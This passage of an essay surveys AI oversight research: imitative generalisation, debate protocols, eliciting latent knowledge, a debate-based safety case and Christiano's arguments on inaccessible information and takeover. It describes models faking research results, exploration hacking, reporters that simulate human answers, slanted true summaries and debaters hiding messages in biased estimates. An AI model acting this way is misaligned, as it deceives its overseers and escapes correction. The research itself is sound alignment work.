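Imitative generalisation, which Christiano proposed and Barnes explains in simplified form, uses this human sense of what is plausible to choose between rules that fit the data equally well. The developers search for a set of written instructions, in this case a guide to dog breeds. They judge each candidate guide partly by how plausible it seems in itself to people who are familiar with dogs but don't know these breeds. They also judge it by how much probability people give to the correct labels when they use the guide to label the training photographs.

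The best guide, *z*, is the one with the highest value of

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here *P*(*z*) is the plausibility that people assign to the guide. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that people who follow the guide assign to the correct label *y* for photograph *x*, and the sum runs over all the training photographs. This is the standard Bayesian way to combine prior belief with evidence. Suppose people give the wolf guide a plausibility of 1 in 10 and the snow guide 1 in 1,000. Since the two fit the photographs equally well, the wolf guide ends up 100 times as probable. But if a strange-looking guide made the correct label twice as probable as its rival did on each of ten photographs, it would gain a factor of 1,024. That would outweigh a 100-fold difference in plausibility, so people can end up with a guide that surprises them.

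Nobody could rate every candidate guide or try each one on every photograph, so the developers train models to imitate people's ratings and labels. After the search, people use the winning guide to label a sample of the new photographs, including some of huskies on grass. A final network learns to imitate those labels and labels the rest. It doesn't have to generalize from snowy photographs to grassy ones, because people with the guide have already done that. Developers can check any of its labels by giving the photograph and the guide to a person.

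Developers could give debaters support for heuristics by going through the training data once and recording what they learned in a form that debaters could cite. A guide to physics problems, for example, might state when energy arguments are more reliable than force arguments, and a debater could refer the judge to that passage. A guide containing everything a large model had learned would be far too long for anyone to read, but debaters could point out the relevant pages and any that looked doubtful.

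### What readable instructions cost

Training a network directly on the labelled photographs takes one step, whereas imitative generalisation needs a guide, a model of how people rate guides, a model of how people use them, and a final network. Imitating a person who consults a thick manual may well be harder than learning to recognise the dog. The search for a guide could take especially large amounts of computation. Developers can train networks efficiently because they can use calculus to work out which way to adjust each of the network's numbers, but they can't do the same for the words of a book. Barnes suggests that people could demonstrate how to improve a guide and that a model could then imitate them, which might make the search more manageable.

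Some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. It is probably easier to teach someone to recognise a dog breed with pictures than with a description, though a written guide could include diagrams. On AXRP, Barnes discussed writing down everything learned by AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Barnes thought that finding such a text would be horribly inefficient and that readers would have no idea what was going on.

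There is also a very short guide that fits almost any data: "copy the output of this neural network". Developers who accepted it would again be trusting the black box they had hoped to avoid. People can rate this guide as implausible, but that helps only if the search finds a readable guide that does nearly as well.

As an alternative to text, Barnes proposes a neural network with written labels on its parts. One label might identify a detector for pointed ears, and another the detector that decides whether the dog is a husky. Developers could adjust the network and its labels together, and people could leave some parts unexplained. Barnes compares this with helping a blind person to sort the photographs. Labelled detectors for fur, ears and tails would make the task much easier than a written guide, which would have to explain how to find the outline of a dog pixel by pixel. People could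 also see if a snow detector was triggering the husky detector on its own, and reject that network as implausible. But a false label could hide this problem. Labelling the snow detector "husky" would not worsen results on the training photographs, so people would have to notice that its connections made no sense for a husky detector.

Even if training took few resources, the final network would still be imitating people who use a guide, which limits what it can do. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes how Christiano hoped to raise this limit with enormous guides, perhaps libraries that another model would explain to people piece by piece. He later came to think that the guide would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network that developers would get by training directly on the data. That would bring the scheme close to interpretability research, which examines a network's internal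 workings to find out what it has learned. In 2021 Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that nobody involved had a version that seemed likely to work, though the direction seemed right.

Irving, commenting on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, saw two ways such a system might still be safe. The estimates people can reach from a limited set of assumptions might be close enough to the model's own that the difference falls within safety margins. Otherwise, researchers would need a way to make the model act only on the part of its knowledge that people can interpret. This second option is the strict restriction on action that would have forced the factory AI to service its pumps in scheduled order, so it would bring back the full capability cost.

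### What newer protocols repair

Theorists have since made more progress with long arguments than with heuristics. A protocol from 2024 avoids obfuscation by making a debater write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge, but it loses the advantage of following a single path. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single path and changes what Bob has to do. The researchers first released the protocol in 2025, and their 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem.

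Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, now only states how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose a part that Bob estimated wrongly and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Her reward increases with the size of his error.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives every claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she cannot find herself.

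But a dishonest Bob can use the same freedom against a sound argument by making all his estimates slightly too low. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability *ρ* if the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* whenever each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has a *ρ* of 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of them essential, has a *ρ* of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the proof could be certain to contain an error.

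If Alice knows a correct argument but can find only unstable versions of it, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because their protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones. An honest Bob can still defeat a false argument that is unstable, so requiring stability makes debate less useful but not less safe. They suggest that debaters might prove the mathematical parts in Lean, a proof-checking language, and debate only the less precise parts.

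Alice must also be able to answer every part correctly, and the splitting must end in claims people can judge. She can split a claim into only a few parts at a time, because the computing power that the theorem allows Bob grows more than eightfold with each additional part. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so training could make a debater honest on nearly all of them and still leave a few wrong answers that no debate would expose.

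*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, replaces this average guarantee with one that holds for each question. Alice again divides her claim into parts, and this time she states which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the parts, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that part.

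Suppose Alice needs a majority of 99 research papers to support her conclusion, and claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her claims are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. But if Alice claims exactly 50 supporting papers, one false claim would destroy her majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. The rules let him reject such an argument as too sensitive.

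The approach still works if each paper needs a similar argument of its own. With three levels of this kind, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false conclusion, and 191 debates have at least a 95% chance. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, almost a million.

Each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does, which should make training easier than with the earlier protocol. The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking people for verdicts without using knowledge of how they reach them. People can allow more sensitive arguments, but then need more debates to catch a false one. For long computations, the loss is therefore the extra debates needed, which can soon become too many to run.

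Neither protocol solves the problem of learned heuristics. Both need an argument that Alice can break down into claims that people can judge. She could treat the training data like the 99 papers and claim that the energy method succeeded on most of the problems. That claim is stable, and Bob could test it by sampling. But the claim that white pixels identified most of the huskies is just as stable and would pass the same test.

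### Putting learning at the centre

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, questions the usual assumption among theorists of debate that an AI surpasses people because it can carry out larger calculations. Computers of any kind are unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP efficiently, let alone those in PSPACE. The paper argues that AlphaFold, which may seem to do something like this, has probably learned what the proteins found in nature are like. On this view, an AI's main advantage may be that it has learned facts about the world that people have not. Some of those facts might be easy to explain once found. But to the extent that they resemble Alice's feeling for physics problems, much of the AI's value would come from the kind of knowledge that debate handles worst.

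The paper models debate as a series of questions. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn this from the verdicts. Nobody tells them the correct answers. The paper measures success by how few wrong answers they propose.

Competition between debaters can get in the way of learning. In one example, a debater called Alice sticks with any answer that wins. Her opponent Bob's goal is to keep his worst-case losses low, but in the worst case he loses every round whatever he says, so this goal gives him no reason to reply well. One time in four, Alice begins with a wrong answer that Bob could have refuted but doesn't, and she then repeats it for ever. Counting only the losses Bob could have avoided fixes this, reducing the expected number of wrong answers to at most 1.5. In another example, even with this change, opposed debaters may be wrong half the time, while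 debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. But debate's usual defence against deception is an opponent trying to win, so developers who chose cooperation would need some other reason to trust the pair.

Errors by the judge can also do disproportionate damage. On some problems where cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need only add slightly more than *k* mistakes over a long run. A judge who occasionally rejects a good argument because it is hard to follow could therefore lead the debaters to make many mistakes for each wrong verdict.

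Despite its emphasis on learning, this analysis does not cover learned heuristics either. The debaters learn which answers and arguments the judge will accept. The analysis assumes that every question has a way of arguing for the right answer that convinces a reliable judge, whatever the opponent replies. Alice has no such argument for preferring the energy method, only a training history that she can no longer present.

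## The argument that safety needs only knowledge relevant to human intentions

A debate-trained system will probably hold some knowledge that it has no way to defend, since no debate protocol so far can handle learned heuristics. Whether this makes the system less safe or only less useful depends on what the missing knowledge is about. The argument that it makes the system only less useful has three premises and a conclusion:

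1. An AI system is safe enough if people can tell when its actions go against what they want.
2. To tell this, people need only intention-relevant knowledge, meaning knowledge that would change whether they approve of an action.
3. The system can convey this knowledge even when it cannot convey the rest.
4. The knowledge that stays unexplained therefore costs people capability at most, not safety.

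For the particle accelerator, premise 3 means that people who haven't learned the physics of the magnets can still find out whether the design gives the AI control over the power supply.

On AXRP, Barnes allowed that premise 2 might be true, and hoped that people could manage without knowing everything a model knows. But Barnes also gave a reason, besides catching deception, for wanting to know everything the model knows: people could then use for their own ends anything that the model might use for other ends. That reason is partly about keeping up with other powerful systems, which premise 1 leaves out. Being able to veto every bad action of their own AI doesn't let people veto what other people's AIs do.

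### Asking only whether people are safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the fullest defence of premises 2 and 3. Its main example is an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose video people like best. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. Both videos would show the diamond in place. But to predict the second video, the AI must have worked out that the camera would be pointing at a photograph, and people would reject the plan if the AI told them this.

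Christiano and colleagues want what they call narrow elicitation. The AI has to honestly answer questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. One such question is "Is the diamond still there?" The AI doesn't have to explain how its machinery defeated the thief. Important events may happen that nobody can understand or even ask about, and the AI may describe them as chance.

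When people take the diamond's place and look safe, the ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs and the cameras recorded it. But the cameras might instead be showing actors, or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny machines. The AI has to tell humans whether the ordinary explanation is true. If it isn't, the AI doesn't have to say which other explanation is correct.

A disease example shows how little understanding this takes. Imagine people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and people ask whether miasma was responsible. If the guests caught a virus, the AI should say yes, because something at the party did spread illness in the way people expect miasma to. If somebody poisoned all ten, it should say no. People then need no virology to find out that they were attacked, although Christiano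 and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy when the human theory is this poor.

They think there is a good chance that such answers would be enough for people to deploy powerful AI safely. As long as people stay safe and have time to grow wiser, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. A person might compare a tomorrow in which they have eaten with one in which they have missed a meal, and choose the future self they would rather trust with the next decision. That future self chooses another, and so on, until someone far along the chain knows enough to judge what the AI did. Meanwhile, the AI only has to keep people safe and gather resources for them to use later. This assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence.

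Narrow elicitation requires less of people than debate does, because nobody has to follow an argument. But it depends on a way to train a model to answer honestly, which ARC did not have.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what such an argument would need if developers relied on debate. Some of the evidence in their sketch doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone could make a strong case with current techniques.

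In one hypothetical case, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. Developers send questions to the agent, which runs in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the developers train it through debate and continue the training while it works, with debates about whether each action is the right next step. They also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes them all.

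The safety case depends on four claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement, and the agent is not avoiding moves that would win | No reliable way to tell whether it is avoiding them |
| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Little knowledge of judges' systematic errors, or of how many real questions the rules can handle |
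| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Continued training on its real work | No protection against a mistake that does great damage at once |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome | Isolation, resets and repeated checks | Slow sabotage through statements that are true but misleading |

None of these claims requires people to understand everything the agent knows. Developers don't have correct answers to check most of the agent's answers against, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, *M*, that would write out every argument and counterargument and have people judge every path through them. Running *M* would be infeasible, but they assume that its answers would be mostly true. If skilled debaters reach the same answers along a single path, people get the benefit of *M* with a tiny fraction of the effort. Training only comes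 close to perfect play, so some fraction of the answers, *ε*, will still be wrong, and the developers need a setting that can tolerate a few errors.

Such a setting is called low-stakes. Let *ρ* be the most harm that any one decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions the agent makes before the next round of training. Over *T* decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system would then be of the order of

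*ρk*√*T* + *ρεT*.

The first term comes from bad behaviour that training later corrects. It shrinks as *T* grows because it is averaged over all the decisions. The second term comes from errors that debate never catches, and it doesn't shrink. In the long run, an *ε* of 0.1% is at worst as harmful as letting one decision in a thousand do the greatest harm possible.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, and successful sabotage would take at least 50 bad ones. With an *ε* of 0.1%, the agent would average 10 bad actions per run, and independent mistakes would almost never reach 50. But an agent that behaved perfectly in four runs and took 50 bad actions in the fifth would have the same error rate. The developers reset the data centre partly to prevent such coordination, though copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. The per-question guarantee in *How to Have a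 Sensitive Debate* would help here, although training would still have to find the honest policy.

The safety case mostly treats unexplainable knowledge as the sufficiency argument would, as a limit on capability rather than a safety problem. Buhl and colleagues note that people may be able to know some truths only through heuristics, and they expect this to reduce the range of questions that debate can answer. They worry more about false claims that have convincing arguments. But their discussion of the safety case's first claim includes a way that heuristics could affect safety. If a model has trouble turning what it learned from data into arguments, training may take too long to reach good play, and then nothing guarantees the low error rate.

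Even an error rate of zero would cover only the questions that somebody asks. The developers' questions are about research and exclude value judgements, so correct answers to them do not show that the agent is doing what people want. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem.

### Recognising which facts matter

Suppose the magnet shape that best focuses the accelerator's beam also lets a little radiation through the north wall into an office. The shape matters a great deal to the people in that office, but they can see this only if they know about the leak. Nobody can sort an AI's knowledge in advance into physics that people can ignore and consequences they care about, because they may need the physics to find out the consequences.

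The problem is clearer with a drug. Suppose a model trained on millions of medical records recommends a new medicine, and 3,000 people take it for a year in a trial. Suppose also that one in every 2,000 people who take it for ten years will develop liver failure, with the cases spread evenly over that time. The trial would produce 0.15 cases on average, so about 86% of such trials would show none. If ten million people then took the medicine for ten years, 5,000 of them would develop liver failure.

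The model may have a basis for predicting this. It has learned from the records a pattern across hundreds of blood measurements that tends to come before liver failure, and the pattern is starting to appear in the trial's participants. But the pattern is a heuristic that neither the model nor any person can state in a form that people could check.

Anyone can understand the claim "This drug will damage some people's livers", and it would change whether patients agreed to take the drug. The claim is therefore intention-relevant, yet its only support is the kind that debate cannot bring out. Premise 2 divides knowledge by subject, whereas debate divides it by whether the judge can see the support for it. Premise 3 requires the two divisions to match, and nothing guarantees that they will.

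Defenders of the argument can reply that people do not have to recognise the relevant facts themselves, because a rival debater earns a reward for pointing them out. On AXRP, Barnes described one copy of a model recommending a plan and another objecting that the plan would give the model a lot of power. If the critic can substantiate this, people reject the plan even if they had not thought to ask about power, and training discourages similar plans.

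There is some evidence that a rival helps in this way. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier experiments in which human judges heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, and judges were more accurate when they heard two debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries and accounted for the judges' prior beliefs. Only the human judges improved. This is a problem for debate training, where a model usually replaces the human judge. A model trained to copy human verdicts might do better than the ones in the experiment, but developers would have to test that.

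In the drug debate, Bob can warn about liver damage, but he has to give the judge a reason to believe him. If there is time, he can use the pattern to predict which participants will have abnormal liver tests in six months. If his predictions are right, he will have a track record to show the judge, like the doctor's log. Without time for that, his warning will sound like one from a debater who has no evidence and hopes to win by frightening the judge.

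A commenter on *Unexploitable search*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that some problems may be too subtle for people to recognise even after the best possible explanation. According to the commenter, the judge needs only enough of a signal for debaters to do better by raising real problems than by inventing fake ones. Such a signal requires much less than an explanation, but an untested heuristic may still fail to provide it.

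People can refuse to act when they can neither confirm nor dismiss a warning. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does something similar when it returns no answer because an argument is unstable. A regulator could likewise reject every drug with an unresolved warning against it.

Refusal preserves the conclusion, but it adds to the capability cost, which then includes every action that people give up because they cannot rule out a danger, as well as the knowledge that the AI cannot explain. Suppose that one proposed drug in 50 has a hidden danger, and that a regulator cannot tell Bob's real warnings from his bluffs. A regulator who heeds them all avoids one bad drug but loses 49 good ones, and some patients will die for lack of those. Refusal also works only if somebody raises a doubt. If Bob has not noticed the pattern, or keeps quiet about it, the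 dangerous drug goes on sale.

### The instrumental policy

A model might not answer honestly even when asked something as simple as whether the diamond is still there. As with Alice's mood, it might give whichever answer will earn the most reward from its trainers, a strategy Christiano calls the *instrumental policy*. It could learn this policy without any intent to deceive, because the policy might fit its training as well as honesty does.

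Christiano and colleagues show how this could happen in the vault. Developers add a part to the AI, called the reporter, that answers questions about what is going on. They train it on simple cases in which people can see what happened, such as when a weak AI tampers with the camera so clumsily that everybody notices. The reporter might learn to translate the AI's own understanding of events into words, or it might learn to simulate a person watching the video and give that person's answer. Both methods give the right answer in all the simple cases. Later, a stronger AI puts a flawless photograph in front of the camera. The translator reports that the diamond has gone, but the simulator reports that it is there, since a person watching the video would think so.

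Developers cannot tell the translator from the simulator by their scores in training, and human error can give the simulator a higher score. If people mislabel 1,000 cases in a million, the translator will appear to be wrong 1,000 times, while the simulator can copy the mistakes and get a perfect score. Developers can reduce this problem by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, but that does not favour the translator when the scores are equal.

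This is a separate problem from recognising relevance, because everyone knows that the diamond matters and what question to ask about it. Premise 2 therefore holds, but premise 3 fails. ARC tried various remedies, such as rewarding reporters for speed or for consistent answers, and found a possible counterexample to each. It was looking for a method that would work no matter how training shaped the model, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. Less demanding methods may be good enough in practice.

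In a debate, a second model can win by exposing a false but believable answer. If Alice says that the diamond is safe, Bob's best move is to reveal the photograph and tell the judge to look at it from the side. But Bob also learns what persuades the judge. If no sensor or test could confirm that there is a photograph, he gains nothing by mentioning it and may do better with a false objection that sounds more plausible. Debate therefore rewards the truth about the vault only to the extent that the judge can get evidence of it.

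Bob might also hold back arguments that he could have won with. Buhl and colleagues discuss a failure called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful moves so that training will not reinforce them. A model might, for example, never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. If the same model plays both sides, neither side will raise the counterargument. The first claim of the safety case requires evidence that this isn't happening, and nobody yet knows how to obtain that evidence reliably. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back.

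### True statements that mislead

An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes invented facts and omitted facts from "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through their framing, emphasis or implications.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured this in 12 language model configurations, including GPT-5.4. They gave each model six true facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three facts in favour and three against. The model wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for instance, more people to invest. Nobody told it to mislead the reader. Across 160 such scenarios, the institution's goal made almost no difference to which facts the models included, but they put favourable facts before unfavourable ones about 4 to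 17 percentage points more often. All the models also described the facts more favourably, for example by calling a cost of up to $8,900 "just $8,900".

Both summaries would pass a test for false statements. But the models had information about what the institution wanted, so the results do not show that they would slant the facts unprompted. The models also faced no opponent who could have restored the balance.

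A research agent has more room to mislead, because it chooses which facts to produce. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of an agent that analyses hundreds of groups within a population and reports the most surprising result. If a treatment has no effect and the agent tests it on 200 groups, about 10 will show an effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The agent can report one of these with accurate figures, so a debate about whether its paper contains untrue claims might not reveal any problem. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect that debating each action as the agent works would help somewhat. The agent would then have to justify running all 200 tests.

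Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater who has to win can still choose which evidence to present. Suppose Alice is arguing, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe, and any one of several pieces of evidence would be enough to show it. She can pick the evidence that suggests neglected maintenance and so leave the judge with a view about who is to blame, although the debate is not about blame. Her opponent, Bob, cannot win by objecting, because her answer and her evidence are both correct.

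Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for an existing debate protocol. At each step of a long computation, Alice states the probability of the next result, and Bob may challenge her if it is too far from his own estimate. Both estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to allow for small differences. Alice can use this allowance to send a message by making every estimate slightly too high for "yes" and slightly too low for "no". In the least sensitive computations that the theorem covers, a bias of up to about 0.04 percentage points hardly affects her chance of winning. But the biases are all in the same direction, and the information they carry grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the bias and *T* the number of steps, until the message is fully revealed. With a bias that small, revealing it would take on the order of several million steps.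 The theorem measures only how much the record of the debate reveals, and does not show that a judge would notice the message or change their mind because of it.

As a partial remedy, Bob may also challenge the average bias over many recent steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, he can catch a consistent bias about a sixth the size of the one he missed before, though the judge has to do more checking. This works because each step has a correct probability to compare with Alice's, whereas there is no standard for how much of the evidence about a bridge should concern maintenance.

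Other proposals try to take away the AI's choice among equally good answers. *Unexploitable search* describes an AI whose advice on experiments is always sound but systematically leaves out whatever the researchers have overlooked. In the game the paper proposes, Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers as evil, and Alice then gives an answer. If the test labels it evil, Bob wins only if he can offer a similarly good answer that passes. Since Alice doesn't know the test, she does best by varying her answers, which leaves less room for a hidden purpose.

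A commenter objected that Bob could swap the labels and call harmless answers evil, which might push an honest Alice into giving harmful answers half the time. Someone replied that harmful answers are rare among the good ones, so an AI that varied its answers would seldom hit on one. The first commenter preferred to penalise the AI for departing from what a human would do next. That would bring back the capability cost because, as someone pointed out in another comment, it would tend to limit the AI to human ability.

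ARC has a similar proposal for manipulation. Narrow elicitation can't tell whether an outcome came from chance or from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person sees nothing wrong with how they reached this decision. But suppose they could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements, had no preference among them, and would have thought the paperclip plan a bad one after watching any of the other 999. The AI can then discount the one odd outcome without anyone knowing how the advertisement worked.

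The same rule could give the wrong answer if most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, because staying sane would then be the unusual outcome. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the AI favour conditions like those humans are adapted to. They regard the whole idea as their best guess, not a solution. Their advertisement example also counts against premise 2 as they use it. How the advertisement works is the kind of fact that narrow elicitation lets people do without, yet anyone who knew it would refuse to watch.

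### Limiting what one mistake can do

People can still limit how much harm any single action does, even if some relevant facts will never reach them. A regulator might allow only 10,000 patients to take the drug at first. Over ten years, about five of them would suffer liver failure, instead of 5,000 among ten million. But one case every two years would be hard to distinguish from liver failure with other causes, so the regulator would never learn whether it is safe to let more people have the drug. Keeping the limit would also deny a useful drug to 999 out of every 1,000 patients.

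Limits work better when people can soon spot a mistake and undo it. A sealed data centre that developers reset after every run is a favourable case, because the agent can affect the world almost only through the papers it sends out. Buhl and colleagues think that early systems could do valuable alignment research under such conditions, but they do not expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to stay within low-stakes settings. Once a few actions can cause a catastrophe, continued training cannot correct them in time, and the third and fourth claims both fail.

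For those systems, they suggest holding the debates before the AI acts. The AI would propose many actions, and training would continue on the proposals, so that people could reject a bad one before it did harm. That might repair the third claim, but it would only partly repair the fourth, because a single dangerous proposal that debate failed to catch could still be enough.

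## The argument that competition favours unexplained knowledge

People who can stop their own AI from doing harm still have to compete with companies and states that run other AIs. Suppose one bank insists on understanding every trade its system proposes, while a rival lets its system trade on any pattern it finds. If the unexplained patterns are profitable enough, the rival may end up with most of the money, however well the careful bank's system behaves.

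Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, built an argument around this worry. What AI systems know, but developers cannot train them to report, becomes a safety problem in his view when three conditions hold together:

1. People care about some inaccessible facts, so they cannot judge a plan by its accessible results alone.
2. Anyone who is blind to inaccessible facts loses out to those who take them into account.
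3. Some AI systems can use inaccessible facts to gain influence, and they pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

Defenders of debate describe the cost as missing some benefits without losing control. That would be true if no system gained influence by using facts it could not explain to humans.

Christiano illustrates the first condition with somebody who cares only about living as long as possible. If life expectancy were accessible, this person could ask an AI which actions would raise it most and follow the advice without understanding it. But most people want their families to be happy, not just to smile on camera, and they care about things that are far away or in the distant future. Christiano adds that if much of what matters happens out of sight, something there may systematically distort the signs people can see. He was therefore sceptical of telling an AI to maximise a single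 measurable proxy for everything people want.

### Copying a rival's plan

A year earlier, Christiano had given a reason to expect that people could keep up. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he supposed that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that gains about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means money, allies and anything else useful for almost any purpose. For example, an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips might begin by building power stations. People who want hospitals can copy that plan and change only what the electricity is used for.

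If the assumption holds, people with aligned AI keep roughly the share of influence they started with. *Inaccessible Information* points out that a matching plan helps people only if they can recognise it. An AI may be able to tell that its plan, *A*, leads to a great many paperclips, while nobody can get it to report reliably whether the matching human plan, *A\**, leads to human flourishing. People then have no grounds for choosing *A\** over the many similar plans that would serve them badly. A company that copies a rival's inscrutable particle accelerator gets the same beam, but it still has to find out whether it controls the copy. Christiano saw two remedies, which were for nobody to act on knowledge like "*A* leads to paperclips", or for people to find a way to learn that *A\** is good for them.

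Wei Dai, a commenter on the 2019 post, had already raised a version of this problem. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that does not. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy and so being unable to copy it. Dai saw a fundamental tension between deferring to users and succeeding in long-run competition.

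Christiano replied that an AI can defer to a user without being limited to narrow orders such as "start a car company". A user could ask an AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it. The AI would choose the method, and it would have learned from an even smarter AI "whose valuations of resources reflect everything that unaligned AIs know". This answers Dai only if the AI learns what the smarter AI knows, and debate training may not pass on a heuristic about which resources will matter.

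Strategy-stealing can also fail between rivals who know exactly the same things, and explaining everything would not prevent this. For example, if burning down a forest gets a company to the next forest sooner, a rival that wants to keep some trees cannot copy the method without giving up that goal.

### The company run by A/B tests

Christiano claims that people lose out by ignoring inaccessible facts. He asks readers to imagine a company that makes every decision by A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to two random groups of users and compare the results, in this case on easily checked metrics. The company would use up every resource it could not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience with it, and its research would stop. It would soon be unable to hire anyone and in trouble with its regulators.

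Christiano fears that inaccessible facts will be just as important in running a superhuman business, and that people who rely on accessible stand-ins will fail as quickly as this company. Business is a relatively easy case because societies work hard to make companies measurable, but judging how a company is doing still requires estimating what its patents are worth and which relationships will prove valuable. He expects inaccessible facts to matter more in biology, cybersecurity and finance. Competitors can make the problem worse by hiding the real costs of a deal.

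The example is convincing about measurement but less so about debate, because people can name and argue about everything the imaginary company ruins. Suppose an A/B test finds that a hidden fee raises this month's revenue by 3%. In a debate, Bob could object that customers who discover the fee will leave, and the judge would see the point without any test. An engineer can likewise explain why a shortcut will make the code harder to maintain. A company run by debates would avoid much of the damage, but it would still go wrong over things nobody can put into an argument, such as an experienced manager's sense that an important client is about to leave. Christiano offers the company as an aid to intuition, and the example doesn't show how much of a business depends on such knowledge.

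It also matters whether the disadvantage grows. Suppose two firms start with equal capital, and insisting on explanations costs one of them a fifth of its capital, once. If both then grow at the same rate, the careful firm permanently holds 44% of their combined capital. Suppose instead that the careful firm loses nothing at the start but grows by 10% a year while its rival grows by 12%. Its share then falls from half to 33% after 40 years and to 14% after a century. People can live with a one-off loss, so the competition argument succeeds only if unexplained knowledge brings faster growth or an early lead that nobody can reverse.

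### Any long-term goal will do

An AI system can gain influence without knowing what is good for people, as long as it has some long-term goal that it can plan for. Christiano describes a system that learns to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes, which developers can check. The same system might then predict, and plan for, its total reward over the next 50 years. Its goal may not carry over so neatly, but the system will still do something far outside its training conditions, and it will probably use any long-term planning skills it has. Christiano writes that "danger just requires anything to be accessible", and this puts people at a disadvantage because they need one particular quantity, their own flourishing, to be accessible.

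People who supervise AI closely might notice such a system early. But in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano observes that people deploying an AI today often have to understand it quite well, and that developers will probably automate the work of understanding a field and applying AI to it. The systems would also have seen far more data about their field than any human.

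The bank's rival in the opening example is a milder case. If the rival's system does what its owners want, influence passes to less careful people rather than to machines. Careful people lose influence either way, but humanity as a whole loses control only when the systems pursue goals of their own. Showing that unexplained trading is profitable does not establish Christiano's third condition, which concerns that loss of control.

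Given the three conditions, he did not find it "very plausible" that debate or amplification, which he had researched himself, could keep AI aligned on its own as systems grow. He argued that amplification would eventually fail to produce some inaccessible knowledge, so systems trained with it would never acquire that knowledge. However, he knew of no other approach that did better on this problem, and he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. He also called his argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance of finding a solution in one of its gaps.

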